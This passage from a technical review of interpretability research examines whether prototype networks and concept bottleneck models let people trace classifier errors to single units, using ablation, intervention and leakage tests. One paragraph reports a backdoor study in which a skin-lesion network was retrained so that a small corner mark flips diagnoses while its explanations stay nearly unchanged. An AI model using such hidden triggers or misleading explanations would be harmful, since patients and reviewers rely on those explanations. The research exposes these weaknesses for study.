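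Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, tested a similar method, ProtoPDebug, on a planted fault. They used photographs of five bird species and added a coloured square to every training photograph of three species, with a different colour for each. The test photographs had no squares. An ordinary ProtoPNet learned the squares as prototypes and did much worse on the test photographs than a network trained on photographs without squares. In ProtoPDebug, a person marks the bad prototypes, and further training penalises any prototype that responds to the marked image parts. With one marked example of each square, the network did as well as the one trained without squares, while a rival method that used pixel-by-pixel annotations of every training image did not.

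This shows that the squares caused the loss of accuracy, but switching off the square prototypes would probably not have corrected the individual errors. The evidence was missing, as it was for the benign skin lesions that lacked a patch, so the network needed retraining to learn other features of the birds.

Natural faults took longer to correct. On five species with misleading backgrounds, the network learned to recognise a chain after a user had rejected its tree-branch prototypes. The user accepted every prototype only after two rounds of corrections. The average F1 score, which combines the share of a class's images that the network finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct, rose from 0.56 to 0.62. On chest X-rays from patients with and without COVID-19, the score rose from 0.26 to 0.54.

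ProtoRSet avoids retraining the whole network. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, keep the prototypes and earlier layers fixed and describe all the last layers that perform almost as well as the best one, which is known as a Rashomon set. Let $w^*$ be the best weights, $L(w^*)$ their training loss and $\theta$ the highest loss the researchers will accept, usually 10% above the best. The set is approximately

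$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^*)^{\top} H\,(w - w^*) \le \theta - L(w^*)$$

where the matrix *H* describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights change. Removing prototype *j* means finding weights in this set with $w_j = 0$. The smallest possible increase in loss is then $(w_j^*)^2 / (2\,[H^{-1}]_{jj})$. If other prototypes can take over the work of prototype *j*, $[H^{-1}]_{jj}$ is large and the removal is cheap. In one network, removing prototype 414 roughly doubled the weight of prototype 415, although the two looked fairly different.

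For a user study, Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species. They asked people recruited online to remove the prototypes that focused on squares, and analysed the choices of 31 participants. The researchers then used four methods to apply each participant's removals and measured accuracy on photographs without squares.

| Method | Average computing time | Average change in accuracy |
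|---|---|---|
| Set the weights to zero | Almost none | −6.4 points |
| Penalise the weights and retrain the last layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 points |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 points, varying widely |
| ProtoRSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 points |

ProtoRSet is fast and reliable, but it did not make the network more accurate on clean photographs. Participants removed 80.8 prototypes on average, though the researchers had counted only 27 that clearly focused on squares. Without retraining, accuracy fell by 6.4 points, so some of the removed prototypes had been supporting correct answers.

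Penalising the removed prototypes' weights and retraining keeps accuracy almost as high, but it can bring those prototypes back. Training restores their weights when this reduces the loss by more than the penalty adds. When Donnelly and colleagues removed up to 100 random prototypes from each of 18 networks, the weights remaining on the removed prototypes grew with the number of removals. Anyone using this method to test whether a prototype caused an error should check that its weight is still zero. Even then, retraining changes the other weights, so a corrected answer does not show that the prototype had decided the original one.

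ProtoRSet also reports when removing a prototype would leave no acceptable last layer. In a network for classifying skin lesions, the researchers removed nine of the 21 prototypes because they seemed irrelevant or redundant, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program warned against removing a tenth that also looked wrong. When they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%, which shows that many correct answers can depend on a prototype that looks like a fault.

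### Does the picture show what the network responded to?

The most serious objection to prototype networks is that they can rate two patches as similar when the patches don't look alike to people. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) took photographs in which a ProtoPNet had correctly matched a bird-head prototype to the bird's head. After they changed some pixels by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for people to notice, the same prototype matched the bird's belly with high similarity. The network still predicted the right species.

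Such changes require deliberate effort, but the researchers found a similar problem with ordinary image compression. They compressed the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEGs. Compressed test photographs of these species matched their prototypes well, but the similarities dropped sharply for the uncompressed versions, which look almost the same to people. Accuracy fell too. If the network misclassified one of the uncompressed photographs, a person would find that the right prototypes were too far away but could not tell from the prototypes' pictures that compression was the reason.

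Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, went further and replaced every prototype in a bird classifier with a patch from a car photograph. They used ProtoViT, a newer prototype network, and chose the car patches whose descriptions best matched the original prototypes. After further training, the best of three versions classified 85.7% of the bird photographs correctly, compared with 87.2% with bird prototypes. The smallest version fell more, from 84.5% to 77.8%. In one correct prediction of a Least Auklet, the strongest evidence was the similarity between the bird's eye and a headlight, which scored 3.23 out of a possible 4.

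This shows that high accuracy is no evidence that the pictures explain the predictions. Ordinary prototypes may be less misleading than the car patches, since the researchers had full control of the network. Baniecki and Biecek also warn of confirmation bias, since people who see two similar patches tend to assume that the network relied on the same similarity. They cite a large 2022 study by Kim and colleagues, in which people evaluated explanations from prototype networks and another method.

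The objection casts doubt on any claim that the headlight prototype activated when it should not have, but it does not change the arithmetic. If removing the prototype corrects an error, then the prototype did decide the answer, whatever its picture shows.

Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always clear why ProtoTree rates an image as similar to a prototype, and suggest showing several matching patches instead of one. They also point to the method in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), which indicates whether, for example, colour or shape matters most to a prototype. This helps, but the explanation is added after training, and these networks were meant to make such explanations unnecessary. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images makes ProtoPNet's matches more stable but lowers its accuracy.

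PIP-Net, a prototype network from 2023, trains on two altered versions of each image and learns to assign the same prototypes to matching patches, which should bring its similarities closer to human judgement. It never replaces prototypes with image patches, so the substitution of car parts does not work on it. But Baniecki and Biecek found another way to mislead its users. They retrained PIP-Net so that a small mark in the corner of a skin photograph would switch the diagnosis between benign and malignant while the explanation stayed nearly the same. In the most accurate version, the mark changed 91% of predictions, and accuracy on unmarked photographs barely changed. PIP-Net's class scores depend only on its prototypes, so the switch must appear somewhere in their contributions, but a person looking at the highlighted patches could easily miss it.

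## Can an error be traced to one named concept?

With prototypes and learned features, people work out what a unit responds to after training, and they can get it wrong. In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the names first, then train one unit to match each name. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this older idea for modern networks. Their bird classifier estimates 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and picks one of 200 species from those estimates alone. Another model grades arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs.

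The first part of such a model turns the image into concept scores, usually between 0 and 1. The second part, the class predictor, turns the scores into a class. Koh and colleagues used a linear layer as the class predictor for birds, so a person can read how much each concept contributes to each logit. A person who notices a wrong score can replace it with the correct value and run the class predictor again, which is called an intervention. The best version of this design misclassified 19.9% of the bird photographs, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

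### What one correction can do

Let $\hat{c}_k$ be the predicted score of concept *k* and $c_k$ its correct value. With a linear class predictor, overwriting the score changes the margin from $m$ to

$$m' = m - (w_{l,k} - w_{p,k})(c_k - \hat{c}_k)$$

where *l* is again the true class and *p* the predicted one. If only these two classes are in contention, the correction succeeds when the subtracted product is larger than $m$.

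Suppose a model mistakes a gull for a tern by a margin of 0.8. If the bird has no black cap but the score for "black cap" is 0.9, and the concept favours terns by a weight of 2, correcting the score to 0 removes the false evidence and reduces the margin by 1.8. If instead the bird's hooked bill is in plain view but the score for "hooked bill" is 0.2, and the concept favours gulls by a weight of 2, correcting the score to 1 supplies the missing evidence and reduces the margin by 1.6.

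An intervention replaces a concept's predicted score $\hat{c}_k$ with the value $c_k$ taken from the photograph, whereas raising a silent unit changes it by an arbitrary amount. If the concept was scored correctly, $c_k - \hat{c}_k$ is close to zero and the replacement changes almost nothing. A successful correction is therefore evidence both that the concept score was wrong and that the answer depended on it.

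This holds only if the "correct" value describes the photograph. Koh and colleagues found the bird annotations noisy, so they replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having them, even if its wings are out of view. Overwriting a score with such a value gives the model some information about the bird's species.

Most wrong concept scores don't cause a misclassification. The bird models got about 3.4% of concepts wrong, or nearly four of the 112 per photograph on average, and still classified at least three-quarters of the photographs correctly. A wrong concept in a misclassified image is therefore not necessarily the cause of the misclassification.

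### Which concept should a person check first?

Checking 112 attributes takes time, so researchers have compared ways of choosing which to correct. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that halving the error rate on bird images took 43 corrections per image when they picked attributes at random, but 12 when they started with those whose scores were closest to 0.5. The advantage was smaller when they corrected related attributes together, in 28 groups. Random selection then took 11 groups, and starting with the scores closest to 0.5 took 7.

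These numbers measure the work of checking, and most of the checked concepts were probably already right, so the numbers don't mean that 12 concepts caused a typical error. Shin and colleagues also tried correcting the scores that were furthest from the truth first, which worked exceptionally well. A person using the model cannot do this because the true values are unknown, but a researcher investigating a known error on annotated images can.

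Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, come closer to counting causes. For each misclassified image, they changed concept scores one at a time until the model gave the right class, and recorded how many changes this took. They ranked the concepts by

$$|w_{l,k}| \cdot |c_k^* - \hat{c}_k|$$

where $c_k^*$ is the value they aim for. This took fewer changes than ranking by weight alone, because a concept with a large weight may already have the right score.

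The share of errors that needed exactly one change would be hard to interpret as a rate of single-unit errors, because some of the changed concepts may have been scored correctly. Zhang and colleagues set $c_k^*$ to 1 if the true class has a positive weight for the concept and to 0 otherwise, without consulting the image's annotations. If the true species usually has a yellow belly, the procedure can switch "yellow belly" on in a photograph taken from behind. The number of changes therefore measures how far an image is from an ideal member of its class.

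The ranking also leaves out the predicted class's weight, so a concept that supports both classes equally can rank first. The procedure can therefore make two changes where one would have been enough.

### Robots with a known rule

With real photographs, it is hard to tell whether an error comes from the model, the annotations or the choice of concepts. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built artificial datasets in which they knew the correct rule and every concept value. In one of them, a model sorts drawings of robots into two invented types, Glorps and Drents. The probability that a robot is a Glorp depends on the score

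$$s = 6n + 8F - 3K - 2E - 16.5$$

where *n* counts how many of five features the robot has (a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears). *F*, *K* and *E* are 1 if it has pointy feet, knees and elbows, and 0 otherwise. A robot with a score well above zero is almost certainly a Glorp, and one with a score well below zero is almost certainly a Drent.

The researchers gave the model all of these as concepts except the elbows, which they still drew in the pictures and used in the rule. The pictures were only 32 pixels wide, and at that size the knee detector, HasKnees, did no better than guessing. A program then chose which concepts to correct, favouring those most likely to change the answer.

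| Source of the corrections | None | At most one concept | At most three | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert, right 80% of the time | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

When corrections used true values, one correction per robot gave nearly the whole benefit. The concept model scored lower than an ordinary network without concepts (about 88%) before correction and higher afterward.

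The concept HasKnees accounts for most of the accuracy gap between the simulated expert and the language model. Each was right about roughly 80% of the concepts, but the language model was right about HasKnees only half the time. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the two sets of answers for HasKnees alone, accuracy with one correction became 84.0% for the expert and 88.5% for the language model. Swapping the answers for any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

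The rule explains why one bad detector causes so many errors. For about 31% of robots, the other listed features nearly balance, so the model's answer depends on the knees. If the knee detector is no better than chance and every other detector is right, the expected accuracy is 84.4%, almost exactly what the researchers measured. In the same rough calculation, supplying the correct knee value would fix more than three-quarters of the errors.

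Correcting the knee concept would also make some right answers wrong, for about 3.5% of all robots. For example, a robot with flat feet, three of the five features, elbows and no knees has a score of −0.5, so it is probably a Drent. A model that wrongly detects knees classifies it as a Drent, but correcting the knees changes the answer to "Glorp", because the false detection had offset the model's failure to account for elbows. The published accuracies show only the net gain, so they understate how many errors this one concept can correct.

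When the researchers removed the concept HasKnees by setting its weight to zero, the model became more accurate before any corrections, because it no longer relied on a guess. But correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the original model, which ended up more accurate. Removing a concept can show that it reduces accuracy, but the model then cannot benefit when a person corrects that concept's value.

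The robots are an unusually clear case. Skirzyński and colleagues applied the same procedure to two real datasets with human annotations, one of skin lesions and one of 25 bird species.

| Dataset | No corrections | At most one | All | Share of the gain from the first correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% | 97% |
| Skin lesions, 7 concepts | 69.0% | 72.5% | 83.8% | 24% |
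| Birds, 312 concepts | 39.6% | 43.6% | 70.6% | 13% |

The program chose the first concept without knowing the right answer, so a better choice might have corrected more errors. The bird figures also come from a single training run. But the difference is large, which suggests that many errors on real images involve several wrong concepts.

### When the concept is missing

The elbows account for most of the errors that remained after every robot concept had been corrected, but no unit in the concept layer represents the elbows. Under the rule, a model given all the listed concepts but not the elbows can reach only about 93% accuracy.

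A second experiment shows the same thing with the feet. The robots have ten kinds of foot, five pointy and five flat, and the training pictures contained six of them. The researchers replaced the single concept for pointy feet with six concepts, one for each kind an annotator would have seen. In the test pictures, 40% of the robots had a kind of foot that was new to the model. For these robots, "false" is the correct value for all six foot concepts.

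With every concept corrected, this model correctly classified 77% of the robots with new feet and 92% of the others. With a single concept for pointy feet, the figures were 91% and 93%. For many robots with new feet, a person could check every concept, find no mistake and still get the wrong class. An error that remains after every concept has been corrected comes from the class predictor or the list of concepts.

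Some newer designs let more information from the image reach the class predictor, which might make up for a missing concept. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three of them, and none outperformed the ordinary network on this task, even when every correction was right. The concept embedding model (CEM) stores a list of numbers for each concept instead of a single score. A separate classifier trained on these lists classified new feet as pointy or not with 99% accuracy. But classifiers trained only on familiar feet were 30% to 90% accurate on new ones, so the model's own class predictor could make little use of this information.

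In another design, ProbCBM, a correction can fail even when the concept matters. The model replaces a corrected concept with a learned list of numbers for "present" or "absent". If its detector cannot recognise the concept, training leaves the two lists almost identical, so correcting the concept has little effect. One test used a simpler rule that depends only on the mouth, feet and knees and makes 87.5% of robots Glorps. ProbCBM classified every robot as a Glorp, and its accuracy was still 87.5% after one concept was corrected to its true value. One correction raised the standard model's accuracy from 83.9% to 95.2%. A failed correction therefore rules out a concept as the cause of an error only if the model can respond to corrections of that concept.

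### A rule that needs every concept

The second benchmark asks a model to decide whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. The 27 concepts state, for each row, column and block, whether it contains the digits 1 to 9 exactly once. A board is valid only if all 27 are true:

$$y = \prod_{j=1}^{27} c_j$$

On a valid board, one false alarm is enough for a wrong label. If each concept is wrong with probability $\epsilon$ and the errors are independent, a model that applies this rule rejects a valid board with probability

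$$1 - (1 - \epsilon)^{27}$$

An error rate of 1% per concept gives a label error rate of about 24%. In roughly seven of eight label errors, exactly one concept would be wrong, and correcting it would correct the label.

An invalid board breaks at least two constraints, and the model accepts it by mistake only if it misses every violation. Correcting any one of the missed concepts is enough to fix the error, so several concepts can each pass the test for the same error. When a valid board has two false alarms, correcting only one of them does not fix the error.

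In practice, the concept errors are far from independent. Skirzyński and colleagues' model reads the 81 digits of a Sudoku grid, some of them handwritten, then checks the constraints. One misread digit can make it misjudge a row, a column and a block at once.

| | 50 pixels per cell | 10 pixels per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Digits read correctly | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| Concepts detected correctly | 97.5% | 92.3% |
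| Boards with a wrong concept, measured | 25% | 59% |
| Expected if concept errors were independent | 50% | 89% |
| Expected if digit errors were independent and each caused a wrong concept | 22% | 59% |

The last row, calculated from the digit accuracies, is much closer to the measurements than the row above it. It also fits the number of wrong concepts, which averages 2.7 per affected board at the higher resolution and 3.5 at the lower one. Correcting a single concept would leave many of these boards misclassified, but correcting a single digit would often be enough. An error can thus involve several wrong concepts that all result from one misread digit in the layer before.

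The class predictor can also cause errors. It is a weighted sum, which only approximates a rule that needs every concept. When given the true concept values for boards with two violations, the standard model assigned an average probability of 89% to the boards being valid. Correcting concepts can't help with these boards, because every concept value is already right.

The researchers also let the model pass uncertain boards to a person, aiming for 99% accuracy on the boards it labelled itself. At the higher resolution, checking one concept settled 19% of the boards it passed on, checking three settled 35%, and checking all 27 settled 61%. Since people know the rules of Sudoku, they can write the class predictor by hand. When the researchers flipped 30% of the training labels, a model with the exact rule lost no accuracy, while one with a learned class predictor lost about five points.

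### Leakage

A concept score can contain information beyond whether the concept is present. Suppose two species both have red wings, but the red-wing detector usually gives one a score of 0.80 and the other 0.95. A class predictor can learn to tell the species apart by this difference. This extra information is called leakage. Overwriting either score with 1 erases the information, so an intervention can change the predicted species even if the detector correctly identified the wings as red.

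Zhang and colleagues explain that the training method affects how much leakage occurs. If the concept detectors and class predictor are trained together, the detectors can stop measuring the concepts they are named for in order to help predict the class. Training the predictor on true concept values keeps the names most reliable, but in use the predictor receives imperfect scores, which it was not trained on. Training the detectors first and then the predictor on their scores is a compromise. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiments, joint training had the lowest error rate, 19.9% compared with about 24% for the other two methods. Some of that advantage may have come from leakage.

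High accuracy does not rule out leakage. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out that if the concept layer is large enough, even random concept scores preserve most of the information in the original network, and a linear class predictor can recover it. Such a model would classify well even though its concept names were meaningless.

Skirzyński and colleagues tested for leakage with a control that replaced concept scores with the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no. This corrects nothing, so any change in accuracy must come from the replacement itself. They compared concepts with human-style labels against three automated sets, two of which used CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. The table shows the change in accuracy on the robots selected for correction.

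| Concepts | Model's own yes/no answers | True values |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts from the rule | 0.0 points | +25.4 points |
| The same, with six separate foot concepts | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Six foot concepts, all concepts labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 |

In the first two rows, the standard model already passes only yes-or-no values to its class predictor, so the control has no effect and the whole gain comes from the corrected values. In the automated sets, replacing the scores caused the loss of accuracy, and in two of them it made no difference whether the new values were true. When the researchers corrected every CLIP-labelled concept, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6%.

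They conclude that the models with automated concepts rely on leakage. Part of the drop could instead come from giving the class predictor unusually extreme inputs, since "yes" and "no" in these models meant scores near the top or bottom of the range seen in training. Either way, a changed answer after an intervention is poor evidence that the concept caused the error in these models. The same control would help with individual errors. If rounding a score to the model's own "yes" or "no" for the concept already corrects the error, the concept's value did not have to change.

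Skirzyński and colleagues measured leakage directly, using two measures that Enrico Parisini and colleagues proposed in 2025. The first estimates how much more a predicted concept reveals about the class than its true value does. The second estimates how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do. ProbCBM scored highest on both. A design called ECBM scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the class directly from the image until someone makes a correction. A low leakage score therefore doesn't show that the concepts explain the answer.

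The most direct way to reduce leakage is to pass only yes or no to the class predictor, but Shin and colleagues note that this also lowers accuracy. One reason, as the robot example shows, is that a detector that cannot detect knees must still output yes or no, and that output counts as much as a confident detection. In the rough calculation from the robot rule, a score of one half for the knees would have given an accuracy of about 91% instead of 84%. Shin and colleagues also tested a compromise in which the model draws several yes/no versions at random according to the scores and averages the resulting predictions.

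### One concept, one class

Shi and colleagues try to limit what the class predictor can learn by removing it. Their model, MM-CBM, uses CLIP to compute concept scores for the image and for the name of each class. If $I_k$ is the image's score for concept *k* and $T_{j,k}$ is the score for class *j*, both with negative values set to zero, then

$$z_j = e^{\tau}\,\frac{\text{sum of the five largest } I_k\,T_{j,k}}{\lVert I \rVert\,\lVert T_j \rVert}$$

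where $\tau$ is a learned constant and the denominator scales for the overall size of the two lists. At most five concepts therefore contribute to each class.

In one example, the model wrongly answered "barbershop", largely because it detected the concept "a sign that says barbershop" in a picture with no such sign. Setting a single number to zero, the concept's score for the class name ($T_{j,k}$), corrected the answer, which makes this one of the clearest published cases of an error traced to a named unit. But the model still detected the absent sign after the edit, and the edit also stops real signs from counting towards "barbershop" in every other photograph.

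In a second example, the model tended to confuse barber chairs with barbershops because it linked the concept "a customer" more strongly to "barbershop". When the researchers gave both classes the same score for this concept, five predictions in a sample of 100 became correct, but two became wrong.

As with FaCT, a person has to run the model again to see what an edit does. When a concept drops out of a class's top five, the sixth-ranked concept takes its place, and the smaller denominator raises the contributions of the other concepts.

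Shi and colleagues also raised the score of every concept labelled as present in an image. On ImageNet, this corrected 41% of the errors, made 2.7% of the correct answers wrong and raised accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1%. As a control, they shuffled which label belonged to which concept, and accuracy fell slightly, to 81.1%. On bird images, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.2% with the real labels and fell to 53.5% with shuffled ones. The gains therefore depend on matching the right label to the right unit.

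The control does not rule out that the edits helped by hinting at the true class. An object detector labeled the training images by searching each one only for concepts associated with its true class. If the test labels came from the same procedure, raising those scores gives the model a strong hint about the answer. The edits also changed many concepts at once, so the 41% is not a rate of single-unit errors.

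Wong and colleagues' count of ImageNet errors lacked a comparison with correct answers, which another experiment by Shi and colleagues provides. When they removed only the concept with the largest contribution, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 59.9% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 43.2% on birds. At least a quarter of the correct answers on ImageNet therefore depended on one concept. The two networks are too different to compare directly, but in a model with so few active concepts, it is normal for even a correct answer to depend on one of them.

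Concepts can also overlap. If a model wrongly detects a dog, it may have active concepts for "dog", "animal" and "pet", and removing one leaves the others. Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, address this by arranging concepts in a hyperbolic space, a curved space with enough room for branching hierarchies. Each concept has a cone, and a general concept such as "animal" has a wide cone that should contain the narrower ones of specific animals. The activation of concept *i* is

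$$a_i = \max\left(0,\; \eta - \frac{\phi_i}{\omega_i}\right)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the angle between the image and the axis of the cone, $\omega_i$ is half the cone's width, and $\eta$ sets how strict the test is. When a person suppresses a concept, the model also suppresses every concept whose position places it under the first.

In one experiment, a simulated person looked at a misclassified image, found a concept that was absent from it but contributed strongly to the wrong class, and suppressed that concept. This corrected 19% more images than the same procedure in a comparable model without the hierarchy. Suppressing random active concepts barely changed the model's confidence, so the effect depended on which concepts were suppressed.

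The 19% compares two models and is not the share of errors that can be corrected this way. A user can also switch off a whole branch of concepts with one action, so correcting an answer may have required changing several units. "The model wrongly detected an animal" may be the most useful explanation, but it describes a group of units. To test whether changing "dog" alone would have been enough, someone would have to suppress it without suppressing related concepts.

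## How can a single cause be told apart from a distributed one?

Correcting an error by ablating one unit does not prove that the unit was the only cause. Several units may each have been necessary, the margin may have been so small that almost any change would have closed it, or the replacement value may have pushed the output towards the true class. A failed ablation is also ambiguous, since later units may have compensated. A researcher therefore needs several tests to tell a single cause from a distributed one, in which no unit accounts for the error alone.

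| Test and result | What this rules out | What is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Of all units ablated in turn, only one corrects the error | Another unit would have done as well | The replacement value did the work |
| Random units and equally strong units rarely correct it | Almost any disturbance would have corrected it | Two or three particular units would each have corrected it |
| Other replacement values also correct it | One unusual value did the work | Later units changed the result |
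| The unit's activation causes the same error in correctly classified images | The activation matters only in combination with the rest of this image | Other units can cause this error too |
| The result is the same with later units held at their original values | Compensation hid or produced the effect | The unit responded correctly and the weights are at fault |

### Ablating every unit, then pairs

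Wong and colleagues tested only the top-ranked unit for each error, although testing every unit in a linear decision layer would have taken little time. Testing every unit in an earlier layer takes longer but is feasible, as Zhou and colleagues showed by removing units one at a time and measuring the effect on accuracy.

If no unit passes, the cause may be spread over many weak units or duplicated. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls the second case overdetermination, and argues that removing one thing at a time systematically misses simultaneous causes with similar effects. The two invented images below have the same margin, and no single removal corrects either.

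| Contribution differences | Margin | Without the largest | Without the two largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1.5, −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ten of 0.3 each, −1.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

In the first image, either strong unit keeps the wrong class ahead when only the other is removed. Removing units in pairs reveals this. A layer of 2,048 units has about 2.1 million pairs, but when two classes are in contention in a linear layer, it is enough to check the two units with the largest contribution differences.

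In deeper layers, the importance of one unit can depend on whether another is active. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore ablates the suspected units and then tests every other unit again. A unit's score is the size of its effect after the first ablation minus the size before it. The method was tested on GPT-2-small, an early language model, with sentences in which John gives something to Mary and the model has to supply her name. For this task, the model relies heavily on three attention heads, the parts of a language model that copy information between words. Removing all three lowers the correct name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads make up for the loss.

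Ordinary one-at-a-time ablation barely distinguishes these backups from other heads. Given a random backup and a random other head, it ranks the backup higher 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Testing again after the first ablation raises this to 94%. Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant unit can give identical results in every single-unit test on the intact network. A full round of single ablations therefore can't show that the other units in a deep network are unimportant, although this problem doesn't arise in a linear decision layer.

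### Would other units have done the same?

Finding a unit that corrects an error is informative only if most other units do not correct it. Wong and colleagues used random features as a control in their study of annotators, and Shi and colleagues shuffled their concept labels for a similar reason. *Where do Models go Wrong?* applies such a control to the corrections themselves. The researchers used a standard ResNet-50, which has roughly 25,000 filters, each the set of weights that computes one convolutional unit. For every misclassified ImageNet photograph, they measured how strongly the network's loss depends on each filter, relative to how strongly it usually depends on that filter for other images. They called this the filter's saliency and switched off the most salient filters first.

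The best result came from switching off about 30 filters, which corrected 12% of errors. Switching off random filters corrected fewer. Switching off even the least salient filters corrected a noticeable number, although it had no measurable effect on average confidence in the wrong class. Many of those errors were presumably near-ties between the wrong class and the correct one. Any count of single-unit errors will include some near-ties, and a control like this one gives an idea of how many.

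In Wong and colleagues' sparse network, changing a single feature corrected 26% of errors, more than twice the share that 30 filters corrected here. The comparison is loose because the filters come from every layer and the researchers ranked them differently, but it fits the suspicion that a sparse decision layer makes errors unusually easy to correct with one change.

Beating random units is an easy test, however, because most random units do very little. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, silencing random neurons had no impact on genre classification, so almost any effect would have stood out. A harder test is to compare against other units of similar strength. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the three name-writing heads in depth, in the damage their removal caused, and in how much their removal changed the model's output. When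 the researchers removed these sets instead, the method ranked the backups above other heads only 40% of the time. Finding the backups therefore depended on which heads they removed, not just on how much the removal disturbed the model.

For a classification error, the equivalent control would be to remove other units whose removal changes the logits by about the same total amount. If this corrects the error as often as removing the suspected unit does, the error is fragile and the suspected unit has no special connection to it.

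In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for the parts of five language models that matter for each of six tasks. When they chose whole attention heads and processing blocks, removing a task's own set usually did more damage than removing random parts of the same number and type. But removing the set for a different task did almost as much damage, so these parts mattered for nearly every task. The difference was only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one method of choosing the parts and 5.4 with another. Ablating a unit in an image classifier could likewise affect one error more than ablating random units does because the unit affects answers of all kinds, as a few of FaCT's concepts do. Ablating it on unrelated images would reveal this.

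Single neurons were much more specific to a task, but the top-ranked ones varied from one example to the next. When Li and Subramani took the top 10% of neurons for each example, typically only about 4% of these were also in the top 10% for at least half of the task's examples. Two examples of what looks like the same mistake may therefore involve different neurons. The choice of neurons also depended on the ranking method. For the same task, only 16% of the neurons that either method chose were chosen by both. This is another reason to ablate every unit where possible, since the result doesn't depend on a ranking.

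### What should replace the activation?

Suppose a researcher replaces the activation $a_j$ of a unit in a linear decision layer with some value *v*. The new margin is

$$m' = m - (w_{p,j} - w_{l,j})(a_j - v)$$

Setting *v* to zero is the usual ablation. Setting it to other values tests different things, as in an invented example with a margin of 0.9, an activation of 2.0 and a weight 0.9 higher for the predicted class than for the true class.

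| Replacement value | *v* | New margin |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −0.90 |
| Average over all images | 0.4 | −0.54 |
| Average over correctly classified images of the true class | 1.2 | 0.18 |

The first two values correct the error, but the third doesn't. The unit is more active than usual for this class, but returning it to its usual level would still leave the wrong class ahead. The error depended on the unit's ordinary activation as well as the excess, so blaming overactivity alone would be misleading. In a linear layer, choosing a single value is unnecessary because the formula gives the point at which the answer changes, here *v* = 1.0. Reporting that point would let readers judge how large a change the correction required.

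In deeper layers, a replacement value can also have effects of its own. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two reasons why an ablation can change an answer. Deletion removes information that the unit carried about the input, and only this effect measures what the unit contributed. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or put later layers into a state that never occurred in training.

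One way to reduce spoofing is to replace a component's activation with the constant that changes the model's predictions least on average over many inputs. On the naming task in GPT-2-small, for the median component, this constant caused 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the average activation, and 17.7% as much as the activation from a randomly chosen other input, which is called resampling. Most of the apparent importance under zero ablation therefore came from spoofing.

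Their experiment measured damage to a model's predictions. When the prediction is already wrong, spoofing could also push the network towards the true class, and the resulting correction would be little evidence of the original cause. Researchers should fix the constant in advance over many images rather than search for a new one for each error. The choice of constant doesn't always matter, though. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they repeated their experiments with averages instead of zeros.

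### Moving the activation to another image

Ablation tests whether an error needed a unit. To test whether the unit's activation is enough to cause the error, a researcher can copy it into an image of the same true class that the network classifies correctly. If the true class leads by *M* in that image and the unit's activation there is $a_j'$, the wrong class takes over when

$$(w_{p,j} - w_{l,j})(a_j - a_j') > M$$

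In the example above, copying the activation of 2.0 into an image where it was 1.2 moves the margin by 0.72. This creates the error only if the true class led by less than 0.72, so one successful transfer may be due more to a narrow lead in the second image than to the unit. It is more useful to measure how often the error appears across many such images and compare that rate with the rate for other units copied from the same misclassified photograph.

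*Where do Models go Wrong?* applies a version of this test to parts of an image instead of activations. The network had classified a photograph of a great white shark as a killer whale. Covering a seal in the picture, which seemed the obvious cause, did not correct the error. The error was corrected when the researchers covered the whole region that affected the ten most salient filters, which also included parts of a boat. The researchers then pasted the seal and boat into 40 other shark photographs. The probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average.

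Because this effect is consistent, it is good evidence that the network associates the region with killer whales. But such a small increase would rarely change a confident answer, so the region was probably decisive in the first photograph only because the other evidence was nearly balanced. The test also does not identify a unit, since the seal and boat affect many filters at once.

### Compensation and the dose of an ablation

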